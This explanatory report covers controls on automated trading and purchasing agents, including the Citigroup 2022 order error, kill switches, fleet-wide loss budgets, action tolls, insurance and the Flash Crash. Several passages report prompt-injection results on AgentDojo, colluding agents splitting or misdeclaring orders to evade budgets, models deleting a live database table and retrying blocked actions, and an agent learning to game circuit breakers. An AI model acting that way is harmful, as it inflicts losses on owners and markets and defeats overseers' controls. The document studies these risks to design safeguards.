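Citigroup's London broker had many more working controls than Knight, but the outcome was still bad. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, describes how one of the broker's traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022 but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. The mistake created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

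A data failure hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, which was about $7,684. Because the price feed was unavailable, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The software had hard blocks and soft blocks, and a trader could override only the soft ones. It displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the full list, then approved a final screen that showed a total of about $196 billion. The controls removed orders in several stages.

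| Stage | Orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks on individual orders | 291 | $196 billion |
| After rejections for missing data or closed markets | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Together, these controls stopped about 94% of the original value, but the remaining orders were still worth more than 400 times the intended sale. Only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold when the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, mainly because the algorithm was supposed to spread the orders over the whole day. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

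The hard blocks failed because they applied to each company's shares separately. At up to $2 billion per order, a basket of 349 orders could reach $698 billion without triggering the value block. A soft limit of $100 million applied to the whole basket, but its warning didn't show the total because market data was missing. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have prevented the incident.

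Human monitoring added little protection. One team didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms in the UK. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of nearly £62 million.

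An AI agent might make fewer typing errors than a human trader, but if it could override soft blocks, it could click through 711 warnings even faster than this trader did. ESMA recommends requiring active input to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. Entering it again gives a person a reason to check it, but an agent could repeat the same wrong number, so a soft block on an agent is useful mainly if a person has to release it.

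### The kill switch

Both firms eventually had to stop their own trading. A kill switch cancels an agent's or a firm's waiting orders and prevents it from sending more. ESMA lists using a kill switch among the possible responses to an alert from real-time monitoring. It also expects firms that use another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so its value depends on how soon it acts. Each minute of delay added an average of about $150 million to Knight's positions. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. At Citigroup, the trader noticed a problem at 09:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the orders and didn't succeed until 09:10:30. A switch that triggers automatically at the firm's threshold removes most of this delay. People can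 then decide whether to start trading again, which is usually less urgent.

### Thresholds for a firm and for a market

How well a firm-wide limit works depends on its size. After the error, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London. This would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is still about 69 times the sale the trader intended. A much tighter limit would block legitimate business. The trader was hedging part of a client transaction that had left the bank with more than $1 billion of exposure.

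Thresholds also go out of date. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the threshold on one control from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets unusually volatile. The control suspended an order if the share price had moved by more than the threshold since the order arrived. Nobody reviewed the change until after the May 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at the old threshold.

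A threshold based on a firm's capital can also be too high to protect the market. A large bank can easily absorb a $48 million loss, but the trades behind that loss coincided with a sharp fall in share prices across Europe. A limit tied to normal trading volume protects the market better. Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed its trading algorithms. The FCA found that the same block would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket.

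Even a limit tied to volume applies to one firm at a time. If ten firms' agents each sell 20% of a stock's average daily volume, every firm is well below 95%, but together they sell twice that volume. No firm can see the others' orders before they reach the market. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but a halt triggered by falling prices comes only after they have fallen.

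## A simulated fleet of purchasing agents with one shared loss budget

Companies also use agents to buy supplies, and the value of an order is a poor guide to how much the company could lose. A buyer can usually cancel a draft order for free and may recover most of the price of a completed one, but a signed long-term contract is much harder to get out of. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared limit for a whole fleet of agents. It charges each order for its residual loss, which is what remains lost after refunds, cancellation and other recovery. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, had already used the name for a running total on military agents, which need a person's permission to continue once they use it up. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of fifty purchasing agents, the budget kept losses within the owner's tolerance in every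 run when its charges were correct, but often failed to do so when they were wrong.

### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Each of the fifty simulated agents buys for one product line. It can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The fleet's owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. If every agent placed one maximum-size order, the fleet would spend $2.5 million, but on an ordinary day the agents buy at different times and stay within the tolerance.

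A run lasts 1,000 time steps. In most of them, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. Then a supplier's price alert makes it rational for every agent to buy immediately, and the chance rises to 5% for fifty steps. On average, the agents therefore propose

950 × 50 × 0.0005 ≈ 24 orders

outside this burst and

50 × 50 × 0.05 = 125 orders

during it. The median order is worth about $15,000, and every order is within the limits for a single agent.

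These agents propose orders at random with the probabilities above and aren't language models. Their buying doesn't raise the supplier's price. The simulation tests the accounting, so it can't show whether real agents would all respond to such an alert.

### Charging each order for its residual loss

The budget works by charging every order a cautious estimate of its residual loss. In the simulation, the owner eventually recovers an average of 75% of an order's value, so the average residual loss is 25%. Recovery varies from order to order, following a Beta(6, 2) distribution (a common choice for random fractions), and for 5% of orders the residual loss is more than 52% of the value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charge c on an order of value v at that 95th percentile:

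c = 0.52 × v.

An order for $40,000 thus uses $20,800 of the budget. With a budget of $250,000, equal to the owner's tolerance, the agents can buy goods worth up to

250,000 ÷ 0.52 ≈ $481,000.

The average residual loss on those purchases is

481,000 × 0.25 ≈ $120,000,

or 0.48 of the tolerance. More than half of the tolerance goes unused because the budget charges each order as if it had turned out badly, whereas only one or two in a group of thirty usually do.

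An agent cannot set its own charge. Trusted software outside the agent works out the type of order from the tool the agent called, the address and format of the request, and later the receipt. If the software can't identify the type, it applies the highest charge that might fit. As long as the software's records are right, an agent under an attacker's control therefore can't get a low charge by describing a nonrefundable payment as refundable.

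### Three ledgers and a reservation

The software keeps a ledger for each agent, for each workflow (the larger job that an agent is working on) and for the owner. Each ledger has its own budget, and an order has to fit within all three. The software handles it in these steps:

1. Reserve: before the order goes out, the software adds its charge to the amount each ledger has already reserved or spent. If any total would exceed its budget, the software refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three ledgers.
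2. Confirm: once the order goes through, the software records the reserved amount as spent.
3. Cancel: if the agent abandons the order, or the owner gets the money back, the software returns the charge to the ledgers.

Suppose an agent tries to place a $40,000 order with an estimated loss of $20,800. The agent has $50,000 left in its own budget and $80,000 in its workflow's, but the owner's ledger already has $235,000 in charges. The order fits the first two budgets but would raise the owner's total to $255,800, which is over the limit, so the software rejects it. This is the same test as a firm-wide threshold under the Market Access Rule, except that it adds up estimated losses instead of order values.

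The software has to check the remaining budget and reserve part of it in a single step. If it reserved a moment after checking, two agents could each see $25,000 remaining and each spend $20,800 of it. In a test on one machine, with the ledgers held in memory, reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second. A working system would be slower because it would have to save every change and keep several machines in agreement.

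If an order doesn't fit within the budget, the software can also pass it to a person. If the person approves it, the charge goes to a separate, recorded allowance, and the ordinary budget stays the same.

### Results with correct charges

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. With only per-action checks, every order went through and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. The average residual loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or $600,000, which implies purchases of $2.4 million at about $16,000 per order. With the budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 of it, as the arithmetic predicts. (Zero failures in 300 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%.)

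Under per-action checks, the average loss grows in proportion to the fleet, by about $12,000 per agent. It stays within the $250,000 tolerance with ten agents, passes it at around 21, and reaches 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or $12 million, with 1,000. The 48-fold figure assumes that the tolerance stays at $250,000 while the fleet grows twentyfold, but a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses. The budget holds losses at 0.48 of the tolerance for every fleet size, but with 1,000 agents it can do so only by blocking about 99% of the purchases they propose.

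Splitting orders defeats the per-action checks too. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces small enough to pass the cap on each order. Under those checks, all of it went through, and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the budget, only $459,000 went through, however finely the attacker split the money. Thirty transfers of $50,000 are charged $780,000 in total, the same as one transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker still used about 95% of what the budget could admit, leaving little for the honest agents.

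Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stops the whole fleet once its observed losses reach the tolerance. (Circuit breakers on exchanges react to prices instead.) When losses were observed immediately, they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When they were observed fifty steps late, they ended at 2.2 times, hardly better than with no breaker, because the whole burst had passed by then. Companies often don't learn how much they can recover from a purchase until weeks later, so the long delay is probably more realistic.

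### The cost in refused orders

The $250,000 budget let through all routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. The burst exhausted the budget, so the software also refused routine orders until the budget renewed. Some of the refused orders would have been good purchases, since the alert made buying rational for each agent. The simulation counts the refused orders but doesn't measure what the owner lost by missing them, so it can't show whether the protection was worth that loss.

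Changing the size of the budget has limited benefit. Halving it still let through 93% of routine orders. Doubling the original budget admitted more of the burst, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs.

Dividing the budget differently worked better. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget cut the amount colluding agents took from $459,000 to $200,000. In another test, when one workflow went rogue, a neighbouring workflow could complete only 48% of its orders. Giving each workflow its own budget, set at 60% of the owner's, raised that to 89%. Letting a person approve up to fifty extra orders per budget period restored 93% of the traffic after the burst but added $75,000 of exposure.

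The budget also limits losses only until it renews. If a budget of $250,000 renews every trading day, the agents can run up $62.5 million in charges over a year of 250 trading days without exceeding it. In a test with three budget periods, agents that paced their orders got 72% of a long campaign through. The owner could add a longer-term limit, but the one in the test, at 1.5 times the tolerance, either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

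### Declared charges and real losses

The ledger guarantees that the charges on all admitted orders add up to no more than the budget:

Σ cᵢ ≤ B.

This holds as long as the software correctly identifies who is spending and keeps one consistent record. The owner, however, wants the real losses Lᵢ to stay within the tolerance R:

Σ Lᵢ ≤ R.

Setting B equal to R achieves this only if the total charges are at least as large as the total losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested cases where the charges total less than the losses. In each case below, the ledger stayed within its budget and showed no sign of a problem.

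| Error | Runs in which real losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers recorded as refundable | 77% |
| Average recovery in the burst falls from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same fall, with higher charges after a delay of five steps | 39% |

When charges were set at half the correct level, they allowed about $962,000 of purchases, with an average residual loss of $240,000. That average is just below the tolerance, so random variation pushes about a third of runs over it. Doubling the budget has the same effect, so it produced nearly the same failure rate. Charges that are too high do less damage. When they were four times the correct level, the agents could complete only 5% of the purchases they proposed, but the owner would notice this quickly and could correct it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that uncertain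 charges should be set on the high side.

Misdeclared transfers were the most damaging error, letting colluding agents move $1.0 million, more than twice as much as with correct charges. The software that identifies order types is meant to prevent this, but a person has to write its rules for every tool the agents use, and a mistake in those rules has the same effect as a false declaration by an attacker.

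A fall in recovery is more likely to happen by accident. If fifty agents overbuy the same goods, they may all try to return or resell them in the same week, and the supplier or the resale market may not take them all. In the simulation, each dollar spent in the burst then loses an average of 75 cents instead of 25. Losses exceed the tolerance once burst orders make up more than about 54% of purchases. The budget has room for about thirty orders, and about 17 of them (14% of 125), or 58%, come from the burst. This is close enough to the threshold that only some runs exceed the tolerance.

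The charge failed because recovery in a burst was much worse than the recovery used to calculate it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe the failure as a problem of correlation, but correlation alone would not have caused it. If every order in a run had the same recovery rate, drawn once from the original distribution, losses on $481,000 of purchases would exceed $250,000 in only 5% of runs, because the residual loss is above 52% in 5% of draws. A company that sets its charges from records of ordinary purchases would also overestimate recovery in a burst, even with years of data.

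Raising the charges once the burst begins works only if the software detects the burst almost immediately. The agents propose 2.5 orders per step during the burst, so the roughly 17 orders that fit in the budget arrive within about seven steps. Detecting the burst five steps late still left 39% of runs above the tolerance, and detecting it ten steps late was no better than not detecting it at all.

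Counting the full price of every order against the budget is simpler and avoids most of these errors. The agents could then buy $250,000 of goods and lose no more than that, even if they recovered nothing. Contracts with penalties can cost more than their price, so they would need a higher charge. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider this design too restrictive. On a mixture of refundable and final orders, their priced budget allowed 1.8 times as much buying as a cap on full prices, but only 1.2 times as much when the types of order were more alike. A company with poor records of what it recovers may reasonably give up that extra buying. The full-price cap resembles the loss budget for options with a known maximum loss.

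### Evidence that agents act alike

The case for a shared budget is strongest if many agents act at once. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo, two public tests of language-model agents. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for shops and airlines. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

The τ-bench analysis compared agents that had received the same task, using 165 tasks with at least three attempts each. The agents agreed on which external action to take, such as paying a refund or updating an order, far more often than they would have if the choice didn't depend on the task. This is weak evidence of herd behaviour because the tasks have right answers, so competent agents that receive the same valid refund request should all pay it.

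The AgentDojo result is more worrying because the agents were working on different tasks. Across 35 hidden instructions with at least twenty runs each, each instruction led to the same kind of external action in 84% of runs on average, and the least effective one did so in 48%. One false message in a widely read source could therefore lead most of the agents that read it to take the same kind of action.

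Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's conclusion that the situation their budget is meant for is "the common case" is too strong for markets. Neither test has prices that respond to the agents or measures how much money anyone recovers afterwards. Unlike a hidden command, a price alert is also an honest signal that agents can interpret in different ways. For example, the language models in Wang and Saxena's simulated share market responded very differently from one another to falling prices.

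### Pricing actions against a safe default

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar control, the Actuarial Action Interface, which prices each action an agent proposes and deducts that price from a reserve. When the reserve can't cover an action, the interface replaces it with a safe default or refers it to a person.

A safe default is the least committing action that still serves the same purpose. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives two examples. The safe default for executing a trade is a paper trade, which records the decision without buying anything, and the default for paying an invoice is to draft the payment for approval. An agent that has exhausted its reserve can therefore keep working, and its owner can see what it would have done.

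The price, which Chen calls a toll, is the extra risk of acting compared with the safe default:

toll = ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the safe default).

Here ρ is a risk measure that can give extra weight to large losses, and the interface charges nothing if the difference is negative. The contract has to fix the safe default in advance because the company running the agent could otherwise reduce the difference, and therefore the toll, by choosing a risky default.

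The interface first quotes a toll for an action, then sets that amount aside and issues a permit for that action only, and finally checks that nothing relevant has changed before the action goes ahead. The check matters in a fast market, where a quote based on prices from a few seconds ago may be too low. Unlike the irreversibility budget, the interface doesn't return the unused part of the toll if the loss turns out smaller than the toll.

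Chen proves that if the estimated tolls are all high enough with probability 1 − δ, the true tolls on all completed actions add up to no more than the initial reserve with at least that probability. Like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's guarantee, this one has the weakness that it depends on the estimates. Standard statistical methods of estimating them can fail when the agent changes its behaviour in response to the tolls, as a learning agent might.

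Chen tested the interface on databases, customer refunds and recorded shop and airline tasks, but not on trading. In a live test, three language models worked on two database tasks. With a reserve of 500 units, the interface prevented all losses in all 30 runs, because the reserve was too small to cover any harmful action. A reserve of 6,500 units was large enough to cover deleting a table that was still in use. Two of the models deleted it in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. A reserve that covers an agent's most drastic legitimate action also covers the same action taken by mistake.

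After the interface first rejected a proposal, the models also made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals that carried a toll. Each new attempt is another chance for the interface to misprice an action.

### Splitting orders within and across boundaries

Chen's tolls depend on what the agents have already done within a boundary, which the contract defines. A boundary might cover one company's actions of one type, in one currency, over a rolling period. If E is the exposure so far and Φ(E) is the total toll for that much exposure, an action that adds ΔE costs

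Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E).

Over a sequence of actions, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total toll is Φ(final exposure) − Φ(initial exposure). Splitting an action into smaller ones within the boundary therefore doesn't reduce the toll.

Chen demonstrates this with customer refunds. An agent tries to pay out $500 when the reserve is 500 units. The first $50 uses no units and each further dollar uses 1.5, so a single $500 refund would use 1.5 × 450 = 675 units, and the interface blocks it. In an earlier version, coupons of up to $50 never used any units, so the agent could pay out the same $500 as ten coupons without drawing on the reserve. With the cumulative toll, the first coupon uses no units and each of the other nine uses 75, for the same total of 675.

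Equal totals aren't enough, though, because the reserve would still cover the first seven coupons, at 450 units, and the agent would have paid out $350 before the interface stopped it. Chen therefore requires the interface to price all ten coupons before allowing any. This works if the agent submits them together, but a trading agent that makes a new decision every few minutes may be unable to predict how many orders will follow.

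The no-splitting result also assumes that losses depend only on total exposure within the boundary and on outside conditions that the agent can't reset by splitting or relabelling its actions. Price impact makes this assumption doubtful for trading, because the cost of ten purchases depends on how quickly they follow one another and on who else is buying. If the toll ignores timing, an agent can take on more risk than the toll accounts for.

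The result doesn't hold across boundaries. If the ten coupons fell into ten separate boundaries, each would again be free. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, shows that this loophole closes if the contract adds up exposure across all accounts, companies and agents under common control. The proof assumes that the operator can't hide any of them, which is hard to ensure in practice because two companies may have the same owner without anyone at the exchange knowing.

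Chen's interface lets several agents share a boundary and prevents them from spending the same reserve twice, though most of Chen's experiments covered one agent's run at a time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe the interface itself as working that way, which understates how similar the two proposals are. Both could enforce a limit on a fleet, and both depend on someone estimating the losses well.

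### Collateral and insurance

Other proposals set rules for who pays after an agent causes a loss. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, under which a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until someone has verified the work. For jobs that involve the customer's own funds, the agent's provider may also have to post collateral, and the customer can buy cover from an underwriter.

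In their example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The customer pays a $0.20 premium and the provider posts $1 of collateral. If the agent loses all $10 and the policy covers the full amount, the underwriter pays the customer $10 and can keep the collateral, for a net cost of $9 before the premium. The premium covers that cost on average only if such losses happen in no more than one in 45 jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that the researchers acknowledge accurate pricing will be the real bottleneck. Insurance therefore doesn't avoid the main difficulty of the irreversibility budget.

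A premium also only moves a loss from one party to another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such transfers from controls that prevent losses, such as reviewing or blocking a risky action. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, these controls reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The losses were estimated using fixed rules because there are no public records of insurance claims for AI agents yet.

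Insurers normally rely on having many customers whose losses are unrelated. Xu and colleagues show why this fails when one event, such as a faulty update to a widely used model, can affect all of them. Let q be the chance of such an event, m the average claim in a normal year and s the average claim in a bad one. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(s − m)²,

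which doesn't fall to zero however many policies the insurer sells. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that raises the average claim from $10 to $1,000. The expected claim is about $20, so an insurer with 100,000 policies might collect $2 million a year. It would pay out $1 million in a normal year and $100 million in a bad one. Xu and colleagues recommend limits on cover, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for shared failures. With limits and exclusions, much of the loss would return to the agents' owners, and with a public backstop it would fall on taxpayers.

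## The Flash Crash of 2010 and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, without any news that could explain either move. The Flash Crash, as this event is known, is the best-documented case of many firms' trading programs harming a market together. It led to new trading halts that apply to every firm at once.

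### How one sale spread

The most detailed official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index then worth about $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

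This rule looks cautious at ordinary volumes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed the trades of more than 15,000 accounts and report that traders exchanged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the three days before 6 May. At 9% of that volume, the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. But volume was much higher that day, and the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first thirteen minutes, or 2,700 a minute.

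Some of the extra volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts to one another. The CFTC and SEC found that these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the market paused, about half the total. Their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The selling program counted all of this trading as volume, so it sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

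A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other traders exchange V contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract it sells leads to m further trades between intermediaries. If the program sells s contracts a minute, the total volume is V + (1 + m)s, and selling 9% of that total gives

s = 0.09V ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + m)).

If V is 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute when nobody resells them, 1,960 when m is 5, and 9,000 when m is 9. Once m exceeds about ten, the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

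The intermediaries could hold only a small part of what the program was selling. Kirilenko and colleagues identified intermediaries as accounts that buy and sell all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other intermediaries, nearly 200 slower market makers, never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 p.m. and the pause, large investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other large investors bought.

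A third group, which probably included many arbitrageurs, accounted for most of that gap. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis cheaply and sold the equivalent shares, or shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell much further. Some market makers had stopped trading. By 2:45:28, the order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

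At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop orders become active when the price reaches a set level, and they can trigger one another in a chain. The safeguard pauses trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. The price steadied and was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08 p.m.

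The selling program still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell when trading paused, so it sold more while the price was recovering than while it was falling. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash on its own, without the shortage of buyers.

The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Falling prices triggered retail investors' stop-loss orders when hardly anyone was buying. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price got nothing back because the sale fell short of the 60% cutoff.

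### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC later identified another possible contributor, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. According to Hedgeweek's report on the court order, his orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book, and he withdrew them at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest fall. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records his admission that he contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million for this and similar conduct on other days.

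Saying that Sarao contributed to an order imbalance is a weaker claim than saying he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price changes. They consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and think the large sale and that day's unsettled market are enough to explain it. They can't rule out that some firms' algorithms reacted to his orders, because those algorithms are secret.

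Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause, the most frequently cited success of a trading halt, caused the recovery. Reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned once they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary for the correction.

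Another theory is that arbitrage between trading venues broke down and the seller then had to rely on buyers in one place. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers "suggestive evidence" for this. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the breakdown cost the seller, the fund that supposedly started the crash, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4–5.6% of the value of its sale.

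*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an early version of the account-level study, concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version instead emphasises that their trading pattern didn't change when prices fell, whereas the market makers' did. These findings can both be true, because a trader that always sells within seconds of buying does little harm on a normal day but pushes the price down when there are hardly any buyers. A firm that tested such a program only on normal days would not find this problem.

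### Why checks on each firm would not have helped

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit." Sarao's orders were unlawful, but the official 2010 explanation does not depend on them or on any faulty orders. The mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and its program sold them. High-frequency traders kept their positions small, as a good risk limit is supposed to ensure. Market makers in the E-mini had no duty to keep buying. Arbitrageurs bought where prices were low and sold where they were high, and retail investors had asked their brokers to sell if prices fell.

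A per-action check would have approved nearly all of these orders. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted six months later, probably would not have helped either, because a firm-wide limit high enough for the fund's hedge would also have allowed the program to complete it in minutes. A minimum price or duration would have slowed the sale. An earlier sale of 75,000 contracts by the same fund, using methods that took price and time into account, lasted more than five hours. But each seller chooses its own schedule and can't tell in advance how other firms' programs will respond.

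### Circuit breakers and price bands

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but they required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and it fell less than that in the crash. Nothing paused trading in an individual stock that was collapsing by itself. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges were preparing a limit on how far a stock's price could move before trading in it paused. Exchanges have used the following system since 2013, with some later changes.

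| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| A large company's share stays at the edge of a 5% price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for at least five minutes |
| A smaller company's share stays at the edge of a 10% band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for at least five minutes |

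The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. Exchanges don't allow trades outside the price bands, which are centred on a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for very low-priced shares and, for many shares, near the close. With a 5% band around $39.98, nobody could have sold Accenture shares below about $37.98 until trading paused or the average moved.

The 7% threshold would probably have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, when the indices fell 9–10% from their opening levels, but most of the damage would have happened before the halt.

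### Evidence from later halts

The new market-wide breaker first halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the 13% threshold. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other industry firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This is encouraging, but the exchanges were judging a system they run, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. On 16 March, the halt came almost as soon as the market opened, and the index still closed 12% down.

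The price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China, but the S&P 500 lost only about 5%, which was not enough to halt the whole market. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, whose prices normally stay close to the value of the shares they hold because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Arbitrageurs can't easily do this when trading in the fund or some of its shares is paused. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, and investors who sold at those prices lost money.

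CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* summarises a study by Madhavan, which found that the division of trading among venues helped explain the extreme price moves of the 2010 Flash Crash. A trading pause in one security can create a similar division in time, because other prices keep moving while that security's price is frozen.

China's experience was worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it fell by 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the loss reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

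China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to act before prices fell another two points. The American thresholds are six or seven points apart, and the first requires a larger fall. Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The episode is good evidence that closely spaced thresholds are risky, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall they caused.

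Economists call this rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a model that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces a similar effect to borrowing. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts before it starts. As the price nears the threshold, they sell shares to pessimists, who will pay less for them, and the price becomes more likely to reach the threshold.

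Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied shares in Taiwan, which couldn't rise or fall by more than 7% in a day. Prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one was weak. The March 2020 working group didn't find a significant magnet effect in the United States. These results may not hold for AI trading agents, because an agent that gets better prices by selling just before a halt could learn to do so routinely without being programmed to.

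### The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock and have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, and bitcoin fell 18% from its record high, according to figures from the consultancy FTI cited in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC that Friday, fifty minutes after the New York stock market closed for the weekend.

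Liquidation is a forced sale that the exchange makes when a borrower's collateral is running out. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange might close the position after a 9% fall, with $100 of collateral left. This protects the lender as long as someone buys at that price. In a crash, the exchange may not complete the sale until the price has fallen by 15%, when the loss is $1,500. The exchange's insurance fund then pays the missing $500, and the sale pushes the price closer to the level at which the exchange has to liquidate the next trader.

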